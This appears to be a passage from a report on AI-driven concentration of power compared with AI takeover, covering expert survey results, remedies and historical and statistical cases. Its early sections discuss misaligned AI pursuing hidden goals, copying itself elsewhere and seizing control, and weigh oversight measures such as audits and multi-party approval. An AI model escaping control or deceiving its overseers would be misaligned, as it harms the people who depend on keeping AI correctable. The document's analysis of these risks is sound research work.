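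Concentration of power overlaps much less with AI takeover when it happens slowly, as income moves from workers to the owners of AI, than when it happens through a coup. Slow concentration doesn't require a model capable of overthrowing a government, and the models involved would pass alignment tests. It therefore supports the case for a separate risk better than coups do.

Sienicki and Sienicki raise a different objection, that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe. They argue that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to explain how the concentrated power would do harm and why courts, elections or other means of correction would fail. Even a long dictatorship does not count as permanent unless there is a reason people could never regain their influence. They hold AI takeover to a similar standard, since showing that an AI system could cause a disaster doesn't show that humanity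 would never recover.

Their analysis also explains why concentration is easy to leave out. They split the total chance of a permanent loss into two parts:

total chance = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − *Q*) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

Here a catastrophe means an acute disaster on the scale of a civilisation, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding permanent loss if one happens. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and *Q* is 80 percent. The chance of permanent loss through catastrophe is then 2 percent. If there is also a 3 percent chance that people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe, the total is 5 percent, and most of it comes from futures without a catastrophe, including those with gradual disempowerment or slow concentration of power.

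### Which outcome would be worse

People who think an AI takeover would be worse than a human one usually argue that it could kill everyone. Rendall and colleagues explain that a superintelligent AI could do this without hating people, since it might use up resources they need to live. A human ruler, however selfish, would probably care about some other people and want them around.

Davidson thinks that a single person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. One reason to agree is that seizing absolute power appeals most to ruthless people, and people can be cruel or vindictive even when it gains them nothing. An AI system that escaped control might still have some of the decent values its developers tried to give it. There is little evidence either way, because nobody has ever ruled the whole world and no AI system has ever seized a country.

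Whether the two risks are separate affects what people should try to prevent. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value, while a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 20 percent, the expected loss is 20 percent of the future's value. If a human takeover ruled out an AI takeover, the loss would be only 10 percent. Someone who accepted these numbers might conclude that a coup would be good on balance.

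That conclusion assumes that an AI takeover is equally likely in every future. But a human can seize power with AI only if the AI hands over the power it wins, which is most likely where alignment has gone well. In those futures, the chance of an AI takeover might have been only 4 percent without the coup. The coup would then mostly displace futures in which nobody took over, replacing an expected loss of 4 percent with a loss of 10 percent.

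Concentrated control could also have benefits. Whoever controlled very advanced AI could make almost everyone richer at little cost to themselves. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI-driven growth might ease conflicts over scarce resources, and that AI could help monitor arms-control agreements or make promises between countries binding. A single dominant power would have no rival to race against, so it could spend more time on safety.

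A world with one dominant power might be safer from AI races, but trying to create one could start a race. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the AI. At most one country can win, and the others might attack before it does. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over AI in normal circumstances, but the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. Countries might avoid such a race by agreeing to develop AI jointly, though they would then have to share control.

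### How 272 experts rated the two risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their ratings. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

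For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were and once assuming they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, but could choose three top concerns from the whole list.

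| | Power centralisation | AI pursuing its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with relevant knowledge | 80 | 125 |
| Chance of catastrophe under current practices | 18% | About 17% |
| Chance of catastrophe with practical precautions | 11% | 9% |
| Chosen as one of three top concerns | 23.5%, the second most common choice | Not among the five most common |

The experts considered the two risks about equally likely to cause a catastrophe. The one-point gap under current practices means little, since the 95 percent confidence interval for power centralisation runs from about 12 to 25 percent. They expected precautions to help slightly less against power centralisation than against AI takeover. One expert said this was because the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to benefit from it, and technical measures alone can't easily reverse this.

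These figures don't measure the chance of a small group taking over. The study's definition of power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could cause $100 billion in losses without anyone gaining control of a government. One expert, commenting on the related risk of unemployment, pointed out that a million software engineers losing $100,000 each would reach that total, even in a future that went well overall. On the study's scale for harm to democracy, an authoritarian takeover counts as severe, and as catastrophic only if it is global or locked in. The figure for AI pursuing its own goals also excludes some harm from misaligned AI, which the study counts in a separate category for dangerous capabilities.

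The experts may also have been more worried than most people, since they specialised in AI risk and many took part because the subject interested them. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The comparison between risks is therefore more useful than the percentages, although experts on different risks may exaggerate by different amounts.

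### Remedies that pull in different directions

Some precautions would reduce both risks, while others would reduce one by increasing the other.

| Remedy | Effect on AI takeover | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised development | Lowers the risk if less racing leaves more time for safety | Raises it, because one project has the best AI |
| Wide access to AI services | Has little direct effect, though more users may find more faults | Lowers it, but the provider keeps the revenue and can cut people off |
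| Open-weight models | Raises it, because nobody can monitor or recall every copy | Lowers developers' power, but whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies |
| Government oversight | Lowers it if officials can stop unsafe work | Lowers companies' power but raises the government's |
| Independent audits | Lowers it | Lowers it for secret loyalties, but does little about open ones |
| AI that obeys the law | Lowers it if the training works | Lowers it for illegal seizures of power only |
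| Approval by several parties | Lowers it, because an AI system has to deceive all of them | Lowers it if no one person controls the parties |

Audits come closest to helping with both risks, because an auditor looking for an AI system's hidden goals uses many of the same methods as one looking for a secret loyalty to the chief executive. Good computer security also helps with both, since it makes it harder for insiders to tamper with a model, for outsiders to steal it and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside AI companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. None of these measures would stop a company from becoming dominant by lawful means.

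To halt dangerous research, a government needs detailed knowledge of what companies are doing and the authority to stop them. But Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let it hold back every company except a favourite. They therefore propose checks on the government too. Legislatures and courts could have their own AI tools, and officials could publish the instructions that govern the state's AI systems. Citizens' groups would need AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses.

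AI that obeys the law would refuse an order to cancel an election illegally, but it might carry out the order if a compliant legislature had first changed the law. Even then, seizing power would be slower and more public, because the leader would have to win votes in the legislature instead of giving a secret order. Law-abiding AI would not stop a company from growing rich within the law and lobbying for rules that suited it.

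Requiring several parties to approve important decisions works only if the parties are independent. Suppose a company can't give an AI system control of military equipment unless its board, a regulator and a committee of legislators all agree. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous request, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve it only one time in a thousand. But if a president has appointed all three and they do what the president wants, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Approval also takes time, so companies and armed forces will press for exceptions in a crisis.

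### The dispute over restricted access

Developers have sometimes withheld their most capable models from the public to prevent misuse. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution (Konwinski, 2026)*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects that withholding them lets a few private companies decide who can work with the best AI and what research they can do. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he thinks people worried about misuse have paid too little attention to the power that restricting access gives to whoever controls it.

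Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which telecommunications and computing companies could have turned into a closed system. Engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee instead designed it so that anyone could connect and build on it, and industries grew up without needing a single owner's permission. Konwinski also argues that openness makes technology safer, because medicine and aviation improved when many people could find mistakes and challenge one another's assumptions. But universities now have barely any access to the most advanced AI, which their own research made possible.

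One argument for restricting AI models is that they can give users dangerous abilities. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may lack only the expertise, and an AI system that supplies it is dangerous even if it works perfectly. Defenders can't always use the same AI to catch up. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Withholding a model could give defenders time to prepare.

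Konwinski's examples don't answer this very well. Openness helps most when people can find and fix a mistake before it does much damage. A bad webpage in the 1990s harmed few people and its author could correct it the next day, but nobody can correct an epidemic that way. Medicine and aviation also combine open research with strict limits on who may sell a drug or fly a passenger plane.

He proposes a research commons rather than asking developers to release everything. This shared institution would have enough computing power and access to advanced models for independent scientists to work on the most capable AI. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He admits that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes it would explore ideas they overlook. The institution would be another gatekeeper, since it would have to decide whom to admit, but it wouldn't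 answer to an AI company. Its researchers could also check companies' claims about which models are too dangerous to share.

A restriction gives a developer more power when it covers more of what the model can do. If a company blocks its model from giving detailed help with making viruses, customers can still use the model to run a business, investigate a government or build a competing product. If the company instead keeps the entire model to itself for a year, only the company can use it for any of this, and the public has to trust its claim that the danger justified the delay.

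## Historical cases of technology concentrating or spreading power

Governments and companies have often tried to keep a powerful technology to themselves. Some used it to gain lasting rule over other people, while others lost their lead within a few years. These cases differ in who controlled the technology, how those in control reinvested their gains, how large their advantage became, and what ended or limited it.

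### Britain in the Industrial Revolution

Hundreds of mill owners, ironmasters and engineers controlled the new machines, and at first nearly all of them were in Britain. Parliament tried to keep the technology there by barring skilled artisans from working abroad until 1824 and restricting exports of much machinery until 1843. Neither rule worked well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and rebuilt its spinning machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory.

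Owners put much of their profit into more machines. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per British worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. After 1840, wages rose faster than output per worker, as we would expect if the new machines needed people to run them. Gregory Clark's figures show wages rising earlier, so historians disagree about how long owners kept most of the benefit.

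Britain never came close to producing most of the world's output. Angus Maddison, who reconstructed national incomes over many centuries, estimated its share at about 1 percent in 1500, 3 percent in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870. Davidson's forecast uses an eightfold rise, which fits these estimates only if the count starts around 1500, long before the steam engine. The rise from 1700 was about threefold, and a similar rise would take the United States to roughly half of world output instead of 70 percent. By 1913 Britain's share was falling because American and German firms had adopted the same technologies and improved on them.

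The gap with countries that industrialised late or hardly at all kept growing. Average income in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. A difference in growth of only 0.7 percentage points a year is enough to produce that change over 220 years. The figure for Mali in 1800 is very rough, and France ruled the country from the 1890s until 1960, so slow adoption of machinery is only part of the explanation. But the comparison shows that a lead can widen against some followers even while it shrinks against others.

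### Spain in the Americas

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in 1519 without the governor's permission, so his invasion of Mexico began almost as a private venture. He had about 500 Spaniards and marched inland with 15 horses. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which had perhaps a quarter of a million people.

Cortés kept using what he had seized to gain more military strength. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed at least 400 of them. Soon afterwards, Cortés sent out two expeditions loaded with treasure to buy horses and weapons. Before they returned, word of his earlier discoveries had brought seven ships with men and supplies, and three more came in early 1521. By April he counted 86 horsemen and more than 800 foot soldiers.

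Historians disagree about how much of his victory to credit to technology. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, considers technology decisive, counting ships and printing presses as well as weapons. Metal armour stopped most arrows, and in open country three horses could turn a losing fight into a rout of the enemy. Guns probably mattered less. Natural History (2024) reports that they were slow to reload and often misfired, and calls warhorses the Spaniards' most devastating weapon.

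The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire would have been impossible without local allies, above all the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to.

Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have lost or starved without allies, but thinks technology kept those allies loyal. Many left after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed 40 Spaniards, and by Cortés's account they came back just after a ship brought powder and crossbows. Much of the evidence for the allies' motives comes from Cortés, who was trying to persuade his king. Townsend herself rejects his claim that he arrested the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, within a week or so of arriving.

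Spain's allies also misjudged what they were helping to build. Dominant cities in the region usually taxed their subjects and left local politics alone, so the Tlaxcaltecs had reason to expect similar treatment from Spain. They kept partial autonomy for the rest of the century, but the empire they belonged to increasingly ruled directly. An AI company that offered governments or firms help against their rivals might gain allies in a similar way, and those allies might also misjudge the result.

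The role of disease is harder to judge. Smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519 and 1520, according to *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002). It struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and he had allied with Tlaxcala before the epidemic. But the Aztecs expelled the Spaniards before smallpox reached the capital and lost to them afterwards, which suggests that the disease helped the Spaniards. Two later epidemics killed another 7 to 17 million people. Acuna-Soto and colleagues think these may have been local fevers made worse by drought, so Europeans may not have brought them. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a wider dispute over whether people died mainly because they lacked immunity or because war, killings and the loss of infrastructure had already damaged their societies.

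Mexico may not be typical of European expansion either. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that before industrialisation Europeans expanded mostly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful states, especially in Asia, and that new military methods played little part. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman (2015) doubts that disease or industry explains how Europeans came to conquer 84 percent of the globe by 1914, and gives more weight to political and economic history. Europeans already held about 35 percent of the globe in 1800, when industry had barely spread beyond Britain, so a group can gain a lot of power before its technology has much effect on economic growth.

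Advantages do not always compound, as the wealth from Spain's conquests in the Americas shows. Cortés became so rich and popular that the Spanish Crown curtailed his power, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. The Crown itself then received large amounts of American silver. *American treasure and the decline of Spain* (Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos, 2022) compares Spain with a weighted average of European economies that had resembled it before 1500. Spanish income per person was close to 40 percent above that average by 1600, but 40 percent below it by 1750.

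Silver raised Spanish prices, which made exports expensive and imports cheap. The Crown also spent part of its share on soldiers and diplomacy in Italy and Flanders. Much of the money therefore left the country. Meanwhile, the Crown came to depend less on parliament, and favoured groups captured parts of the state. Abad and Palma, in *The Fruits of El Dorado*, find that England and the Netherlands gained the most in Europe from American metals. Comparing Spain with its neighbours can suggest what might have happened if Spain had received the silver later, as they did, but not what would have happened if nobody had found it.

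### The East India Company

The East India Company used loans and bribes in London to keep its monopoly, and it became a government in India. Its directors answered to shareholders, but from 1661 they could raise their own ships and soldiers and decide when to fight, according to Inkstick Media's *The Company and the State*. In 1757 the Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after winning over one of his generals. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the region's taxes.

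The East India Company used taxes to pay for soldiers, who took more territory, which brought in more taxes. Open's *The First Predator* describes how, within a few years, 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers were in effect ruling Bengal. By 1803 the Company had 260,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British Army.

Money explains more of this than better weapons, which made little difference. Indian rulers had good artillery and hired European officers to train their infantry, and British engineers later copied the rockets of Mysore, a state in the south. But by the end of the century Bengal gave the Company a yearly surplus of 25 million rupees, while Mahadji Scindia, one of its main rivals, struggled to net 1.2 million from his territories in Malwa. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* argues that Indian financiers then chose to back the Company because it offered their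 capital more security. Their loans strengthened the Company, which made it a safer borrower.

Dalrymple (2015), in *The East India Company*, presents the conquest as a century of plunder by a corporation. Roy (2013), in *Rethinking the origins of British India*, focuses more on how the Company built a state, and attributes its success partly to taxable resources and its rivals' strategies. Those rivals relied on local chiefs to collect taxes and so received very little revenue per head, according to a review of Roy's work in Open, whereas the Company disarmed such intermediaries and took control of both taxation and force. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can plunder a region and still govern it more effectively than its previous rulers did.

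The Company remained vulnerable as it grew. In 1772 it had debts of £1.5 million and owed the government £1 million in unpaid tax. Parliament rescued it the following year and took the right to regulate it in return. Even in 1803, when its army was enormous, the Company spent £14.0 million and took in £13.5 million, according to the encyclopedia article *East India Company*. Its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the British Crown took over the next year, ending a century of company rule without returning any power to Indians.

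### American railroads in the Gilded Age

Railroad construction took 2.24 percent of American output a year between 1870 and 1890. *AI's railroad to corruption*, by Zuckerman, compares this with an estimate of 3.63 percent a year for American data centres from 2025 to 2032. A fairly small number of executives and financiers controlled the railroads, and many farmers had only one railroad that could take their crops to market.

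Much of the railroads' money came from the government, which gave the companies a reason to seek political influence. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress granted railroads about 130 million acres, an area larger than California. The men who ran the Union Pacific paid inflated prices to a construction company they also controlled, Crédit Mobilier. One of them, Congressman Oakes Ames, sold the construction company's shares cheaply to his colleagues. State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, so a railroad that dominated a legislature could influence the Senate too.

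Historians disagree about whether railroad companies were powerful because they were well run. Alfred Chandler, in *The Visible Hand* (1977), credited railroad managers with developing modern corporate administration. In *Railroaded* (2011), Richard White describes the transcontinental lines as badly run companies that built ahead of demand and survived through political favours. White's account fits Zingales's argument that dominant firms without a better product have the most reason to lobby.

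Regulation came slowly and worked badly at first. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, but the Supreme Court sided with the railroads in 15 of the first 16 cases it heard about the commission's decisions. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised one company president in 1892 not to fight the commission because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Congress did not let the commission set maximum rates until 1906, 37 years after the first transcontinental line opened.

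Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railroad leaders had wanted federal regulation because price wars were ruining them. Other historians give more credit for the regulation to the farmers and merchants who campaigned against high rates. On either view, the companies were less secure than they looked. By 1894 about a quarter of US railroad track belonged to bankrupt companies, and lorries later took much of the freight that had once had no alternative to rail.

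### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and after 1946 the law put their production under a civilian commission. If a sudden technological lead were enough to dominate the world, this monopoly should have been the clearest opportunity.

The United States' early monopoly on atomic bombs gave it only a limited military advantage. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The American army had also shrunk rapidly after the war, while Soviet troops occupied much of Europe.

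American leaders tried to benefit from their monopoly on atomic bombs. Their 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy would have required other countries to accept inspection before the United States gave up its bombs, and the Soviet government rejected it. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay, recounts the historian Waqar Zaidi's work on this and similar attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. All of them failed, although more modest international oversight survived. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States responded by flying in supplies and sending bombers to Britain, none of which were equipped to carry atomic bombs.

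Rosenberg's figures suggest that the United States could not have conquered the Soviet Union. But the stockpile was growing quickly, and George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) treats American restraint as a puzzle. Some prominent people suggested threatening war before the Soviets could build a bomb. But most American officials found an unprovoked attack repugnant, and many thought they had plenty of time. In July 1949 American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviets tested one the following month.

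Soviet scientists were capable, and they had detailed designs from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb project. A lead that depends on secrecy can therefore disappear without warning. An AI lead might be more useful than a nuclear one, since its holder can use a model for thousands of tasks as soon as it exists, while the bombs could do little except threaten and destroy. But an AI lead might also be easier to lose, because a thief only has to copy a file, whereas Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after they had the designs.

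### The printing press

No one gained lasting control of printing as it spread through Europe. Johannes Gutenberg developed his press in Mainz around 1450, then lost much of his equipment to his lender, Johann Fust, in 1455. Venice gave a German printer a monopoly in 1469, but it lapsed when he died the next year, and the city soon had dozens of competing workshops. By 1500, printers worked in more than 200 European cities. They reinvested their earnings in type, paper and new editions, and competition among them drove down the price of books.

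After printing spread, some of the power that the Catholic Church had drawn from its control of texts moved to townspeople. In *Printing and Protestants*, Jared Rubin (2014) found that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. To separate the effect of printing from cities' other advantages, he used their distance from Mainz, since printers spread outwards from there. Merchants also gained, as printers sold manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping that were useful in trade. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) found that cities with early presses grew about 60 percent faster in the sixteenth century than similar cities without them.

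Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print transformed religion and science by making texts uniform and permanent. Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often pirated or full of errors, and that printers and readers had to work for generations to make them trustworthy. If Johns is right, print's effects depended heavily on who organised the book trade.

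Rulers also learned to use the press. Protestant princes, as well as merchants, gained from the Church's losses by seizing the wealth of monasteries. The Church published a list of forbidden books in 1559, and in 1557 the English Crown gave one London guild control of most printing, which it kept, with interruptions, until 1695. Printing presses were cheap and easy to copy, which made central control difficult, but governments could still achieve a good deal of it by licensing printers.

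### Catch-up growth in East Asia

By Maddison's estimates, the United States produced about 27 percent of world output in 1950, and its companies held most of the technologies that other countries wanted. They reinvested in research and factories, but they also sold their know-how. In 1952 AT&T began licensing the transistor to other manufacturers for $25,000, partly because it faced an antitrust suit. The Japanese company that became Sony bought a licence soon afterwards.

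Japan began borrowing technology from abroad in the 1870s, when its government sent officials to study Western factories and hired foreign engineers. South Korea and later China grew quickly in a similar way. China's economy grew nearly 10 percent a year for three decades after its reforms of 1978. At 10 percent a year, an economy becomes 17 times as large in 30 years, while one growing 3 percent a year becomes 2.4 times as large, so the faster economy gains on the slower one by a factor of seven. A chart in Forethought's essay on national growth shows that by 2022 Japan and South Korea had closed most of the gap with American income per person, and China had reached roughly a third of the American level.

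Copying technology took a great deal of organisation. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden credits the South Korean government, which gave cheap loans to chosen companies but expected them to meet export targets. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) gives more credit to schooling, saving and stable economic policy. The leading country's consent also mattered. The United States opened its markets to Japan and South Korea because it wanted prosperous allies in the Cold War, and it might not do the same for a country it saw as a competitor in AI.

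Economic growth can spread power among countries while concentrating it within them. The South Korean companies that received the loans became family-controlled conglomerates, a few of which still dominate the economy. South Koreans forced their military rulers to accept free elections in 1987, but China's Communist Party stayed in control as the country grew. All three countries relied on plentiful, fairly cheap workers to enter export industries, a route that Trammell and Patel expect automation to close.

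| Case | Who controlled the technology | Where the gains went | Size of the advantage | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Britain | Many private owners | More machines and factories | 9 percent of world output in 1870 | Copying by American and German firms |
| Spain in the Americas | Private expeditions, then the Crown | Arms and horses, later European wars | Income nearly 40 percent above the comparison in 1600 | Inflation, lost exports and weaker institutions |
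| East India Company | Directors and shareholders | Soldiers and territory | 260,000 soldiers in 1803 | Debt, Parliament and the 1857 rebellion |
| American railroads | Executives and financiers | Track, land and political favours | The only route to market for many farmers | Bankruptcies, regulation and lorries |
| Atomic bomb | The US government | More bombs, slowly at first | A monopoly for four years | Few usable bombs, restraint, then Soviet research and spying |
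| Printing press | Printers in over 200 cities by 1500 | More presses and cheaper books | No lasting lead for any owner | Easy copying |
| American industry after 1945 | Mostly private companies | Research, factories and licences | 27 percent of world output in 1950 | Catch-up growth in Asia and Europe |

### Why adoption can matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain why inventors so often fail to keep their lead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology (one with uses across the whole economy) through many industries than by inventing it first or dominating the new industry that makes it.

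A country that copies a technology can gain more from it than the country that invented it, if more of its firms use it. Suppose a machine raises a firm's output by half, and all firms start at the same size. If the country that invents the machine gets it into only 20 percent of its firms, its total output rises by 10 percent. If another country copies the machine and gets it into 60 percent of its firms, its total output rises by 30 percent.

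Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. In the late eighteenth century, Britain had no clear scientific lead over France, but it had many more mechanics who could install and adapt machines. A century later, Germany dominated the new synthetic dye industry, while the United States spread machine tools through its factories and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. The United States stayed ahead by training more software engineers and using computers in more industries. In each case, Ding gives much of the credit to education that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

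This is good evidence against the idea that the country with the best AI model will automatically dominate. But these technologies took decades to spread, largely because people had to learn new skills and reorganise their workplaces. AI systems could do some of that work, which might give followers less time to catch up or let the leader adopt its own inventions before anyone else can. Military uses may not need wide adoption, since one government programme was enough to produce the atomic bomb.

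Ding also explains which country leads, but says much less about who holds power inside it. Broad adoption could strengthen a country while leaving its citizens with less power.

### The problem with famous cases

People remember Cortés because he won, but other Europeans failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528, also with horses and steel. About 300 men marched inland, and only four survived to reach Mexico. Hernando de Soto died on the Mississippi in 1542 without founding a colony, and roughly half of his men died as well, though Townsend includes him among the Europeans who repeated Cortés's success elsewhere. The East India Company lost its first war against the Mughal Empire, in the 1680s, and had to pay a fine and ask for a pardon.

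Choosing cases by their outcomes can make a rare event look common. Suppose 200 groups in history gained an early technological lead and 10 of them turned it into lasting rule. If historians remember 8 of the 10 successes but only 4 of the 190 failures, two-thirds of the remembered cases end in lasting rule, although the true rate in this example is 5 percent. The actual rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of early leads. The same problem affects cases in which technology spread power or an early lead did not last, because the printing press and the nuclear monopoly are famous too.

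The Spanish conquest of Peru and the Portuguese capture of ports around the Indian Ocean came within a few decades of Cortés's victory. Luck is unlikely to explain all three successes from one corner of Europe, so experience, ships or weapons probably gave these expeditions a real advantage. Such an advantage could still usually fail to produce lasting power.

How these cases were selected matters less for the more modest claim that people have at least sometimes used one kind of power to gain another in a repeating loop. Cortés bought horses with treasure, and the East India Company paid for soldiers with taxes that earlier soldiers had won. Other people have also interrupted such loops, as Parliament did by taking over the Company and regulators did with American railroads, though it took decades.

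All of these groups depended on people who could change sides. The Tlaxcaltecs could have left Cortés. British mill owners needed more workers as they bought more machines, which helped them bargain for higher wages. Railroad workers stopped trains across much of the United States in 1877, and even the atomic bomb needed its team of 39. People also learned from those they fought or worked for. The Englewood Review of Books' review of *Power Over Peoples*, a history of technology and empire, notes that Native peoples in the Americas took up the horses that Spaniards had brought. Slater memorized English mill designs and took them across the Atlantic.

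An AI workforce would remove only some of these limits. Automated soldiers might not have rebelled in 1857, but the Company would still have run short of money in 1772, and Parliament could still have demanded control in return for a loan.

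## Statistical studies of technology, revenue and political control

Studies that compare hundreds of places, or many decades, give a better sense than famous cases of how often a lead in technology turns into lasting power, because they also count the places where little changed. Nobody has data on AI that does most human work, but there is evidence on separate steps of the process, such as whether police AI reduces protest and whether oil money makes a government less answerable to its people.

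### Facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring a self-reinforcing loop that involves AI. It examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial-recognition systems, whether those systems reduce later unrest, and whether the contracts help suppliers develop more products. If all three happen, a government's spending to control its people helps fund better tools for doing so.

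The data cover 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020, almost 3 million government purchasing contracts, and the software that 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms registered with the government. The prefectures in the table are administrative areas one level below a province.

| Step | What the researchers compared | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest leads to purchases | The same prefecture after calmer and more troubled quarters | About 18 more incidents in a quarter go with 0.7 more police AI contracts in the next, where the average is 1.7 |
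| Purchases reduce unrest | Prefectures with more and less police AI, in weather that favours protest | One standard deviation more police AI (a typical difference between prefectures) cuts the effect of the weather by a quarter |
| Contracts lead to innovation | Suppliers before and after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest | About 10 more software products within two years, around half of them for commercial customers |

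Unrest and AI purchases might rise together for some other reason, such as a prefecture's rapid growth. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular prefecture protest that day. The storm has no obvious effect on what the police buy three months later, so if purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped to cause, the unrest is probably the reason. Purchases did rise, and by more than in the simpler comparison. However, the method depends heavily on protests elsewhere, because weather alone did not strongly predict local unrest.

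The evidence that AI reduces unrest is weaker. The researchers measured how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in prefectures that already had different amounts of police AI. They did this because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Their central estimate is a reduction of a quarter, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to about a half. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that police use matters more than having a local government that likes new technology. However, the difference between the estimates for police and non-police AI could still be partly chance.

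News reports are also an imperfect record of protest. If police got better at keeping protests out of the news, these data would make it look as if they had prevented those protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed reports of local unrest, and that they found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

Before they won their police contracts, the suppliers had not been releasing software any faster than other firms, which is evidence against the main worry about the supplier results, that police choose firms that were about to grow anyway. After winning them, the suppliers released about 10 more products than firms whose first contract came from a different kind of agency in a place with similar unrest. That gap shrank to about 4, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers controlled for firm size and contract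 value. They consider this adjustment too strict, since money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. Counting products is also a crude measure, because ten minor programs count for more than one breakthrough.

Even if every estimate is right, the loop may not grow. Police in this study bought AI in response to unrest, so if the AI prevents unrest, they have less reason to buy more. The loop would continue only if suppliers' new products made the police more effective, or if other customers paid for development once police orders fell. Suppliers did become 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, but nobody tested whether their new products reduced unrest any further. Beraja and colleagues also don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

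### Later evidence on surveillance

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, supports the finding about protest with separate data. It uses 8.2 million street-level photographs to locate surveillance cameras in China and matches the cameras to 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Protests became rarer within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, but some seem to have moved a few hundred metres away. The city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may also control protest in other ways.

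National totals seem to show the opposite. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has expanded, and that the 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. Protests could rise even if the technology works. If anger over wages and land would have raised protests from 100 to 160, and AI prevented a quarter of those 160, the count would still have risen to 120. But the totals show that China is far from having a population that can't protest.

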